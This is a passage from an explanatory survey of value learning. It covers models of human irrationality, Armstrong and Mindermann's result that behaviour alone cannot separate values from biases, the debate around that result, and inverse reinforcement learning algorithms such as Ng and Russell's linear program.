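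If the model instead penalizes departures from a default policy, each option's probability is proportional to its default probability multiplied by exp(β × U). Suppose the default is a habit of making coffee on 80 per cent of mornings. A person with this habit who likes the two drinks equally is exactly as likely to produce the ten-day record as a person with no habits and βd = ln 4. LessWrong's entry on utility extraction describes a related proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who interpret inconsistent choices as cases where habits and other simple learned responses override deliberate planning. They hope that neuroscience can predict when this happens. Even if it can, somebody has to decide that the planning, rather than the habits, expresses the person's values.

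The formula also handles similar options badly, a weakness economists call the red bus/blue bus problem. If βd is ln 4, the person makes coffee with probability 4/5. If we add a second jar of the same coffee and count it as a separate option, the formula predicts 8/9, although nothing the person cares about has changed. A learner that saw the person choose coffee 80 per cent of the time from these three jars would infer a βd of only ln 2, half the true value.

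β can also change over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a learner can infer from someone who is still working out how to get what they want. They model this person either as converging to the best Boltzmann policy or as having "no regret", meaning roughly that the person's average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. In each case they prove guarantees for some ways of inferring preferences, or prove that no guarantee is possible. To illustrate a changing β, suppose the person in the kitchen has just moved in, and β rises steadily from 0.18 on day 1 to 1.82 on day 10. The average is still 1, but the tea on day 10 now counts for much more than the coffee on day 1, so the odds in favour of d = +1 over d = −1 fall from about 400:1 to about 94:1.

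### Mistakes with a pattern

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent, so with enough data the learner can average them out. But many human mistakes are correlated. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise will conclude that this person likes smoking, and will become more confident every day.

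Evans and colleagues model two kinds of systematic error. One is false belief, where the person chooses sensibly given what they think is true. The other is hyperbolic discounting, where the person divides the utility of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k is a constant. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth 55 after discounting. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth 3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth 3.23. They therefore plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

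In the paper's main example, Alice is walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. She takes the shortest route to the café, but turns into a donut store just before she gets there. The other donut store was closer to where she started, so she would have gone there if she had only wanted a donut, and she would have kept walking if she had only wanted the café.

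Temptation explains both why Alice sets out for the café and why she stops for a donut on the way. Suppose a donut gives her 10 points when she arrives and takes away 8 a step later, while the café gives her 2 points on arrival and 8 a step later. The totals are 2 for the donut and 10 for the café. At the start, the donut store is four steps away and the café six. With k = 1, the donut is then worth 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.67 to her and the café 2/7 + 8/8 = 1.29, so she heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.67, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call Alice "Naive" because she doesn't foresee this change. Beth, who is "Sophisticated", knows that she would give in and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

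Their learner starts with a prior over the person's utilities, beliefs, type of discounting, value of k, and level of Boltzmann noise. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute a joint posterior over them. From Alice's walk, the learner infers that either she chooses very randomly or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to the donut store overall, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

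In another test, the same person ends up at the donut store twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, and a higher one if the prior makes very noisy choosers less likely. A learner without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker preferred the café rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence or knowing whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. Some suggested that Alice didn't know the nearer store was open, or that Beth was heading for the noodle shop and found it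 closed. The learner and the participants agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each walk. Both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation, an explanation that fits the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

The third experiment showed 50 people the three walks in which the walker chose donuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority and give a margin of error of 7 points. But 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50, and a 95 per cent interval would be about twice as wide, so the result is compatible with an even split. Even so, a striking number of people thought the walker preferred the place visited less often.

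These experiments show that the learner reasons somewhat as people do about simple stories, but not that it gets anybody's preferences right, since Alice and Beth have only the preferences the researchers gave them. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

The same two errors could explain the ten-day record. If the person mistakenly thought the coffee had run out on days 5 and 10, their choice of tea on those days is no evidence about their taste. Leaving those two days out raises the probability of d = +1 from 0.856 to 0.954. Alternatively, the person may be trying to give up coffee and have succeeded only on the two days they chose tea. In that case they may well prefer tea overall, even though they chose coffee four times as often.

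### Attitudes to risk

People also differ in how they respond to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average total reward. They give the example of choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have won nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. A risk-neutral person would make the same choice in both cases.

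Lazzati and Metelli therefore describe the person with two functions. The reward function r scores each step, and a second function U converts the total reward into its value to the person. The person chooses the policy that maximises the average of U(total reward). If U is a straight line, the person is risk-neutral, and if it flattens out as the total rises, the person is risk-averse. Suppose the gamble pays out half the time and U is the square root. If the person starts with nothing, the €50 is worth 7.07 and the gamble is worth 6.12 on average, so the person takes the €50. If the person starts with €1,000, taking the €50 gives a value of 32.40 and gambling gives an average of 32.77, so the person gambles.

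To see whether people behave like this, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point in a five-step decision problem, depending on how much money they had collected. Ten gave answers that depended on the money. This is good evidence against the usual assumption that only the current state matters, but weaker evidence for this particular model, because many other models also take past winnings into account. The choices were also hypothetical.

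Learning r and U together would be the most useful result for value learning, but Lazzati and Metelli describe it as the most challenging version of the problem. They solve an easier version in which the learner already knows r, such as the amounts of money, and infers only U. Even then, many different U functions usually fit the person's behaviour in a single decision problem, and some of them predict different behaviour elsewhere. Observing the person in several problems can narrow them down. When outcomes are certain, U doesn't affect what the person does, so the coffee and tea choices give no information about it.

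A learner that infers U must also determine how to use it when acting for someone. A person who refuses a gamble may need the money for rent, or may panic at the thought of losing. In the first case, an AI acting for them should be equally cautious, and in the second it probably shouldn't. Modeling caution as a function separate from U makes the caution easier to see, but doesn't show whether it is a value or a mistake.

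### Christiano's argument about unlimited data

Each of these models handles one kind of error, which a researcher had to think of and write down. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that modeling human error would still be the hard part even with unlimited data and computing power. He imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and using it to find any reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical difficulties, and says it remains wide open.

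Like Shah, Christiano starts from the premise that an AI meant to outperform people has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. This requires a model of error, so Christiano considers modelling error the main part of the problem.

Ordinary machine learning can't also learn the error model from the data, because it usually chooses between models by their accuracy, and different error models, paired with different preferences, can be equally accurate. Suppose the person in the kitchen is modelled either as a coffee lover with β = 1 or as a tea lover with β = −1, with the same strength of preference. Both models predict coffee on 80 per cent of days, so they are equally accurate however many days the learner sees.

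That leaves writing the error model by hand. Christiano says that existing error models are very simple, such as random noise with a bias towards better actions, whereas human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If we ask what the brain is optimising, the most principled answer may be reproductive success, which isn't what we want to learn. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. Progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it more likely that we will learn the question wasn't well defined.

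Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. A learner can infer where people want to go by watching them drive, but the same approach probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. This seems right, and it explains how the models of Evans and colleagues can be useful without coming close to solving the general problem. Alice's tendency to give in to donuts when she is near them can be described in one sentence, but nobody has a comparably simple description of the mistakes people make when designing cities.

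People infer each other's goals much better than chance, so workable assumptions about the errors people make in choosing must exist. Evans and colleagues rely on this when they use human judgement as their standard. But people are good at this mainly in familiar situations, and an AI meant to outdo them will have to interpret their behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

Another reply is to model people as agents with limited computing power. Suppose someone declines to shoot off their own foot, but later must say whether some distant digit of pi is even, knowing they will lose the foot if they are wrong, and answers incorrectly. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has to conclude that the person prefers to lose a foot when asked about mathematics, whereas one that assumes limited computing power concludes that the question was too hard and gives more weight to choices people understand. This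 improves on Boltzmann noise because it predicts which decisions will go wrong, but it is hard to say which limited agent a person resembles. The commenter who proposed the idea started with a version of AIXI restricted in running time and program length, but accepted that it would probably make different mistakes from a human and that the proposal left most of the problem to the choice of prior.

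In a third approach, the AI would observe how people's choices change as they get more information and time to think, and extrapolate to someone with unlimited amounts of both. This replaces a model of people's errors with the assumption that information and reflection remove errors without changing the person's values. The assumption is plausible for the digit of pi, but less plausible for a smoker who has known the risks for twenty years.

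Other commenters thought Christiano's problem assumed too much about what behaviour can reveal. An agent might want both X and Y but be wired so that only its desire for X affects its actions. Even a complete table of its behaviour would contain no trace of the desire for Y, so the learner would have to look inside the brain. People do hide some desires, even from themselves. But if a desire never influences anything a person does or says, it is hard to see how a brain scan would distinguish it from a passing thought.

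The most practical reply is to aim lower. An AI might not need to know whether people would prefer a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta if it knows enough about their values and limitations to avoid catastrophic actions. Where it can't tell what they want, it could leave them able to decide for themselves. This would need a much shorter error model, but it gives up much of the appeal of inferring a utility function, which was that an AI could make such decisions better than people can.

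## Inferring values and biases together

If nobody can write down the mistakes people make, the learner might infer them from the same behaviour it uses to infer people's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both the mistakes and the values. They define a choice model, which they call a planner, as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A person is then modelled as a pair (p, R), with observable policy p(R). The planner p captures all of the person's skill, bias and confusion.

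Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, assume that the learner already knows everything the person would do. In the coffee example, it would know that the person makes tea every fifth day and coffee on all other days. The learner only has to split this policy into a planner and a reward function.

### Any reward function fits any policy

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores R and always returns π will do. So the person in the kitchen might love coffee, love tea or care only about the colour of the mug, and in each case some planner leads to the same drinks. Watching the person in new situations doesn't help, since a planner can respond to each new situation in any way at all. (Some of the ambiguity that remains when the learner knows the choice model does go away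 with more situations.)

Bayes' rule doesn't get around this. To find the probability of the policy given a reward function, the learner has to sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The first factor is 1 if p(R) = π and 0 otherwise, so it is easy to compute. But P(p), the probability that a person plans in a particular way, has to come from information other than the policy.

A learner that can't rule out any reward function may do great harm whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann make this precise with a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal is corrupted. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of following π when R is the right reward function. Then for every policy π that the learner could follow,

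max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. The half arises because −R is a candidate whenever R is, and it negates every score. Suppose under R the best policy scores V, the worst scores W and the learner's scores v. The learner's regret is V − v if R is right and v − W if −R is right. These add up to V − W, so at least one is half of V − W or more.

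Say R gives 1 for each coffee and −1 for each tea over ten days, so the best possible total is 10 and the worst is −10. A learner that pours coffee every day has a regret of 0 if R is right and 20 if −R is right. If it pours five of each, its regret is 10 in both cases, and no plan guarantees less.

This bound describes the worst case and doesn't imply that −R is likely. A learner with good reason to think −R improbable could pour coffee and expect to do well, but it is hard to say what that reason could be.

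### Three explanations that fit too well

Impossibility results of this kind usually disappear once we assume that simple hypotheses are more probable. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, had already proposed a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour, building on Solomonoff's simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy fails here, at least as a general solution. They measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by its Kolmogorov complexity, and construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For the person in the kitchen, the pairs are these:

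| Planner | Reward function | What a learner with this reward function makes on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: makes tea every fifth day and coffee otherwise, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for tea on every fifth day and for coffee on other days, 0 for anything else | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for tea on every fifth day and for coffee on other days, 0 for anything else | Tea |

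In the first row, the person wants nothing and follows a script. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. In the third, they do the wrong thing every day. All three pairs reproduce the ten-day record perfectly.

The greedy pair contains the goal "make exactly these choices", which was a problem for Kosoy's formula. The forum post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* gives a similar warning about looking for the simplest utility function that would make an ideal optimiser behave as people do.

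The degenerate pairs are simple because we can build them from any pair that fits the policy π. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives π, and a short program can then build each degenerate pair from π. If this takes at most c extra bits, no pair that fits can be more than c bits simpler than a degenerate one.

A second argument reverses the sign of the reward function. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R. The coffee lover with β = 1 and the tea lover with β = −1 are one example. The reversed pair differs by only two minus signs from the intended pair, which describes the person's real values and biases, so the two are about equally complex. A learner that adopts the reversed pair will choose the worst available action by the person's real values.

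Two pairs of about equal complexity can still differ greatly in probability. If the minus signs in the reversed pair add 10 bits, a simplicity prior makes the intended pair about a thousand times as probable. But the intended pair may not be the shorter one. In most programming languages, the code to pick the smallest number in a list is as short as the code to pick the largest, so which pair is shorter may depend on the language's conventions.

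### What is proved and what is argued

Armstrong and Mindermann prove outright that any reward function fits any policy and that the three degenerate pairs fit too. Their two complexity results hold for any language in which the operations they use, such as applying a planner or negating a pair, add at most c bits. They can't prove that c is small, because c depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is very long. They call a language reasonable if its c is one "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

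Neither result implies that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the intended one. To support that claim, they conjecture that any pair people would accept as a sensible account of somebody's values and biases is well above the minimum complexity, and they give three informal arguments for this.

Human irrationality is complicated. In experiments on anchoring, people asked to think about the last digits of their social security numbers were then willing to pay more for goods if those digits were high. A full account of someone's biases would have to include how strong this effect is for that person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about the rational answer to some well-known puzzles about risk, sometimes changing their minds after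 hearing an argument. So choosing one way to split a policy into values and biases adds information that isn't in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If we also count running time, the indifferent pair still does well, since it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function still allows at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

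### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, accepted the formal results but argued that they don't show that Occam's razor is insufficient. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, and the shortest description of the policy may be the intended planner applied to the intended reward function. Each degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair and be slightly longer than it.

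Suppose that the intended pair takes 1,000 bits and that turning a policy into a degenerate pair adds 10 to the length of the policy's program. If the intended pair is the shortest program for the policy, each degenerate pair takes about 1,010 bits and is about a thousandth as probable. If some other program produces the same policy in 900 bits, each degenerate pair takes about 910 bits and is about 2⁹⁰ times as probable as the intended pair. The theorems are compatible with both cases.

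Kokotajlo thought that the informal arguments weren't enough to decide between them. The intended pair may well be complicated, but the policy comes from a brain and is complicated too, so only their relative complexity matters. The intended pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every other way of producing the policy. The long search is still unfinished, but so is the search in physics.

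Kokotajlo also meant the comparison with physics to show that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions. A degenerate explanation would have empty initial conditions and a law that every event happens exactly as it did. If such explanations defeat Occam's razor for values, he argued, they should also defeat it for physics.

Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting a person's policy. Nobody doubts that Occam's razor can do that, he said, but splitting the policy into values and biases is a further step. Kokotajlo answered that physicists need a similar split to work out what would have happened under different conditions. For example, if the only law were that events happen as they did, it would follow that publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

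Armstrong's main counterargument used a bias function, which gives the amount that a person's choice loses in each situation. If the person in the kitchen values coffee at 1 and tea at −1, the function is 2 on every fifth day and 0 otherwise. For a real person it would be complicated, whereas for the degenerate pairs it is the same number everywhere. A program for the intended pair must therefore be able to produce two complicated things, the policy and the bias function, and a program that can produce both is usually longer than one that produces only the policy. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the conclusion, because if the shortest program for the policy works by running the intended pair, producing the bias function takes very little extra code. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but said that somebody would have to support it, and that it counted against the idea that nobody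 had found a simple way to derive the biases from the policy.

Kokotajlo seems to be right on this point. The conjecture remains unproved, and the informal arguments mostly show that the intended pair is complicated in absolute terms. But his hypothesis also requires the brain to have one part that represents what the person wants and another that pursues it. One commenter said they would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drives their behaviour. Kokotajlo didn't believe the hypothesis himself. He expected the simplest account of a person to have many components, so people would have to debate which components an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

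Even if the hypothesis is true, the intended pair might have an advantage of only a few bits over its sign-reversed version. That is a small margin, because a system that chose the reversed pair would work against people instead of serving them. Armstrong said that a couple of bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but other nearly degenerate ones would take their place, and anyone who kept excluding them would end up defining the right answer by hand.

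Another commenter thought the learner should have to explain what people say as well as what they do. A person who says "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising" seems to be telling us which of their choices are mistakes. But speech is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner can produce that sentence as easily as any other action, so the learner has to know when to believe people before it can learn from their statements.

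### Adding assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong. Armstrong has since developed a research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences from assumptions of this kind.

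*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to the question of how many assumptions would be enough. In the optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", and the learner forms general categories of preference, belief and bias that match ours. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain far more information than the labels. Without the labels, the learner could treat those texts only as more behaviour to predict.

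In the pessimistic scenario, the three categories don't separate cleanly. Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally close to a taste and has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, so moral feelings about purity draw on the machinery of disgust. A learner might sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors on unlabelled cases. More intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier whose training pictures leave the categories unclear.

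Herodotus is supposed to have written that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A person who reads this as evidence about values asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and whether he was exaggerating. Answering each of these questions requires an understanding of preferences and biases that the learner is still trying to acquire.

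Armstrong wrote this in 2020, and today's language models can discuss anchoring or hindsight bias as fluently as most people. This fluency makes the optimistic scenario look more likely than it did then, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar cases, where people disagree and have written little for a model to learn from.

Sammy Martin, a commenter on the post, suggested making fewer assumptions by comparing what people do with what they approve of. A difference between the two may reveal a bias, while whatever stays the same is more likely to be a preference. For example, people are more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. This would help with the smoker who wishes to quit. But the comparison can't detect a bias that affects actions and approval equally, and it assumes that the person's real preferences are the same in both, which is itself a normative assumption.

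### Learning biases from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a planner from data under only weak assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They then added one of two assumptions, either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

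Shah and colleagues simulated people with programs that moved around randomly generated grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One program planned optimally. The other five were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each program also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula, making twelve in all. The learner received 8,000 policies from one program at a time. The researchers scored the inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

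In the version with known rewards, the network first learned to predict policies from reward functions on 7,000 tasks. The researchers then fixed the network and adjusted the reward functions for the other 1,000 tasks until its predictions matched the observed policies. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the reward functions together. These are the average scores:

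| Method | Six programs without noise | Six noisy programs | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to plan by the Boltzmann formula | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting near optimal | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Planner and rewards learned together, starting from scratch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
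| Exact planning calculation, assuming near-optimal behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

The fifth row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without the near-optimal starting point, the method recovered almost none of the reward, yet it was the best at predicting what the programs would do in new grids with the same rewards and different walls. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal program's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version with the near-optimal start. A learner can therefore get better at predicting behaviour while getting much worse at inferring the reward behind it.

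Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner improves results, but by much less than using a neural network in place of an exact calculation worsens them. This holds for the programs without noise, where the exact calculation scored 96 even though it assumed the wrong planner for most of them. Many of these programs still ended up at the best square, so the learner could find it without modeling their biases. But with noisy programs, the exact calculation did far worse than either learned planner.

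The results for the noisy hyperbolic discounters are the most informative about systematic bias. The learner scored about 99 with known rewards but 76 to 77 without them, which is no real improvement on the 75 to 77 scored by the network that assumed Boltzmann choice. So in these cases the near-optimal assumption was enough to get the sign of the values right, but correcting for the bias seems to have required examples with known rewards.

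Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, rely entirely on such examples and drop the planner. They train a network on pairs of behaviour and known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, this does as well as any method could from the same behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' grids, their method matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for all twelve programs.

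They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one experiment, the demonstrations showed the arm circling a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. The network learned to correct for this. A robot trained on the rewards it inferred scored 0.93, against 0.96 for one trained on the true rewards, on a scale where reaching the goal at once would score 1. In another experiment, the arm gestured towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. Training on the inferred rewards gave a score of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the true rewards, while methods that imitated the demonstrations scored zero or less.

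An arm that reliably heads for the wrong side is much like the sign-reversed planner, and the network handled it well because the labels showed which way the reversal went. The labels serve the same purpose as normative assumptions. They took almost no effort to produce for a simulated arm, since the researchers had chosen its goals. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 labelled states. When they cut this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each, the score on a task that required picking up an object fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

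Researchers could collect labelled human behaviour by telling volunteers what to aim for in a game and recording how they play. But the guarantee holds only if the learner is later applied to the same kind of behaviour it was trained on. Someone's mistakes in a game with points may not resemble the mistakes they make about careers or friendships, and nobody has a dataset of people's lives labelled with the correct values.

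More recent work often infers something narrower than a whole planner. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that first watches a person's demonstrations, then requests more that target features of the task it may have misunderstood. Suppose a person carrying coffee pays no attention to how close the cup passes to a laptop until the robot asks about it. A learner that treats all the demonstrations alike will underestimate how much the person cares about the laptop. The method uses one reward function for both sets of demonstrations and gives each set its own rationality parameter for each feature, so the learner can attribute the earlier carelessness to inattention. This assumes that the question changed what the person noticed and not what they valued, which is a modest and plausible assumption for a task this small.

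### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern a learner that knows only what a person does. In an appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand that Bob can beat only if he has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. Two exactly opposite reward functions can explain the call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

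If Alice is a program, we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first version clearly wants money, and the second wants Bob. But this conclusion relies on the variable names. Someone has to establish that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and the quantities in a brain have no labels.

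A commenter called Veedrac raised a related objection to the sign-reversal argument, saying that even if simplicity cannot separate two mathematical functions, it might still separate a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who perversely pursues bad ones. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong answers that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the agent. He says they feel like a fact because evolution gave us all similar machinery for empathy. An AI without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and it "would not be wrong".

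Veedrac compared this to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things lower numbers, but that doesn't make it a matter of interpretation which of two things is hotter. The comparison has some force, because pain and pleasure differ physically, and a learner that could recognise them would have a reason to reject the hypothesis that people seek out what they hate. The learner would still have to assume that pain is bad for the person who feels it. That assumption is normative, though almost everyone would accept it, and it settles much less than a full reward function would.

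Muehlhauser and Helm hope that neuroscience can use this kind of evidence to separate deliberate planning from habit. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) offers another way to use it, starting with cases where people's choices don't reflect their preferences. In one experiment, children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would receive the treats from the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five and got the two. A learner that saw only which tray they chose and which treats they received would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

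Sotala's proposal uses the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent receives at a given moment, and a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Sotala suggests that the brain stores its value function partly as affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept. Someone attacked on a particular street may come to dread the street itself, much as a learning algorithm passes a low value back to the states that led to a bad one. The feeling also changes with the body's needs. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats deprived of salt start to want it even before they have tasted it while deprived. On this account, human values are concepts that people have come to feel good or bad about because of past rewards, and now care about for their own sake.

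A value learner built on this idea would first learn what a person experiences as rewarding, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an outcome the person has never considered, it would predict how rewarding life in those circumstances would be and what the person would come to feel about it. Unlike a list of choices, the map could represent a conflict between two values. But Sotala concedes that how a person resolves such a conflict may depend on the order in which they consider their dilemmas, so the map might not produce a single ranking.

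The map would also show that the three-year-olds liked treats, which their pointing concealed. But the brain has partly separate systems for wanting and liking, and drugs or injuries can affect one without the other. Sotala bases human values mainly on liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but calls this an intuition that needs more investigation. A learner that counted wanting instead could reach different conclusions from the same brain scans about an addict, or about a climber who is miserable on every mountain but keeps going back.

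## Algorithms that compute an answer

Once the designers have settled who the agent is, what has utility and how utility leads to choices, a computer can work out the utility function from the agent's observations and choices, at least for a small world. Most of the algorithms belong to inverse reinforcement learning and describe the world as a Markov decision process, which has a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Each state also has a reward, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, for each step into the future, so later rewards count for less.

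Using this format means assuming answers to several of the earlier questions. The learner receives the record as pairs of states and actions, so it doesn't have to find a person in a video. It is also given what each action would have led to, and only the rewards are unknown.

### Ng and Russell's linear program

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a learner that knows the person's whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under that policy, Pₐ the table for taking some other action a, and R the list of unknown rewards. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative a,

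(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the person will collect from there. The condition requires the person's next action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. This puts linear constraints on R, like those Chajewska and colleagues derived from single decisions. Sequences of decisions were difficult for them because the learner didn't know what the person would choose later, but here the policy specifies those choices.

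A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the constraints. To get a more useful answer, the program maximizes the margin by which the person's action beats the next-best action, summed over all states. It subtracts λ times the total size of the rewards, which favours answers with few non-zero rewards, and it caps the size of each reward. Computers can solve linear programs of this kind quickly and exactly.

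If a person makes coffee every day and the state is the drink they have just made, the constraint reduces to R(coffee) ≥ R(tea). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns 1 for coffee and −1 for tea when λ is below 2, and 0 for both when λ is above 2. It would return the same numbers for somebody who hates tea and for somebody who likes it almost as much as coffee. The sizes of these rewards come from the rule for choosing between candidate reward functions, a rule that Ng and Russell present as a heuristic.

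The method is still in use. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) rewrote it as a few lines of code for a standard solver. They tested it on a 16-by-16 grid where 10 per cent of moves went in a random direction. The solver took 1.65 seconds, and the best policy for the inferred rewards matched the true best policy in 94 per cent of the squares.

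Inconsistent behaviour is harder to handle. Because the ten-day record contains both drinks, the program has to treat them as tied and returns zero for both. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing such a record into stretches with different subgoals and fitting a separate reward to each. They test this on a simulated snake that chases a moving reward, but they tell the program when the reward moved. For the coffee drinker, somebody would have to decide beforehand that days 5 and 10 had a different goal. A version in Dong (2026), *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, instead lets the person's action be worse than an alternative but penalises each shortfall, so the teas can count as mistakes.

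A learner usually sees only some of a person's behaviour, not the whole policy. For this case, Ng and Russell treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, and find the weights in a loop that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes. The learner starts a list of policies with a random one. It estimates how much reward the person and each listed policy would collect, then solves a linear program for the weights that make the person's reward exceed the policies' rewards by the most. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, the learner adds it to the list, and the loop repeats.

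Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can perform about as well as the person without finding the right weights. If coffee is worth a and tea b, the person earned 8a + 2b by making eight coffees and two teas in ten days. A learner that makes the same number of each earns the same total, whatever a and b are. This is enough for imitation, but to do better than the person, the learner has to know whether a or b is larger.

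### Maximum entropy

Many policies can produce the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose between them by taking the probability distribution over paths with the highest entropy, which means it matches the counts and expresses no further preference. In a world without chance, the result is

P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

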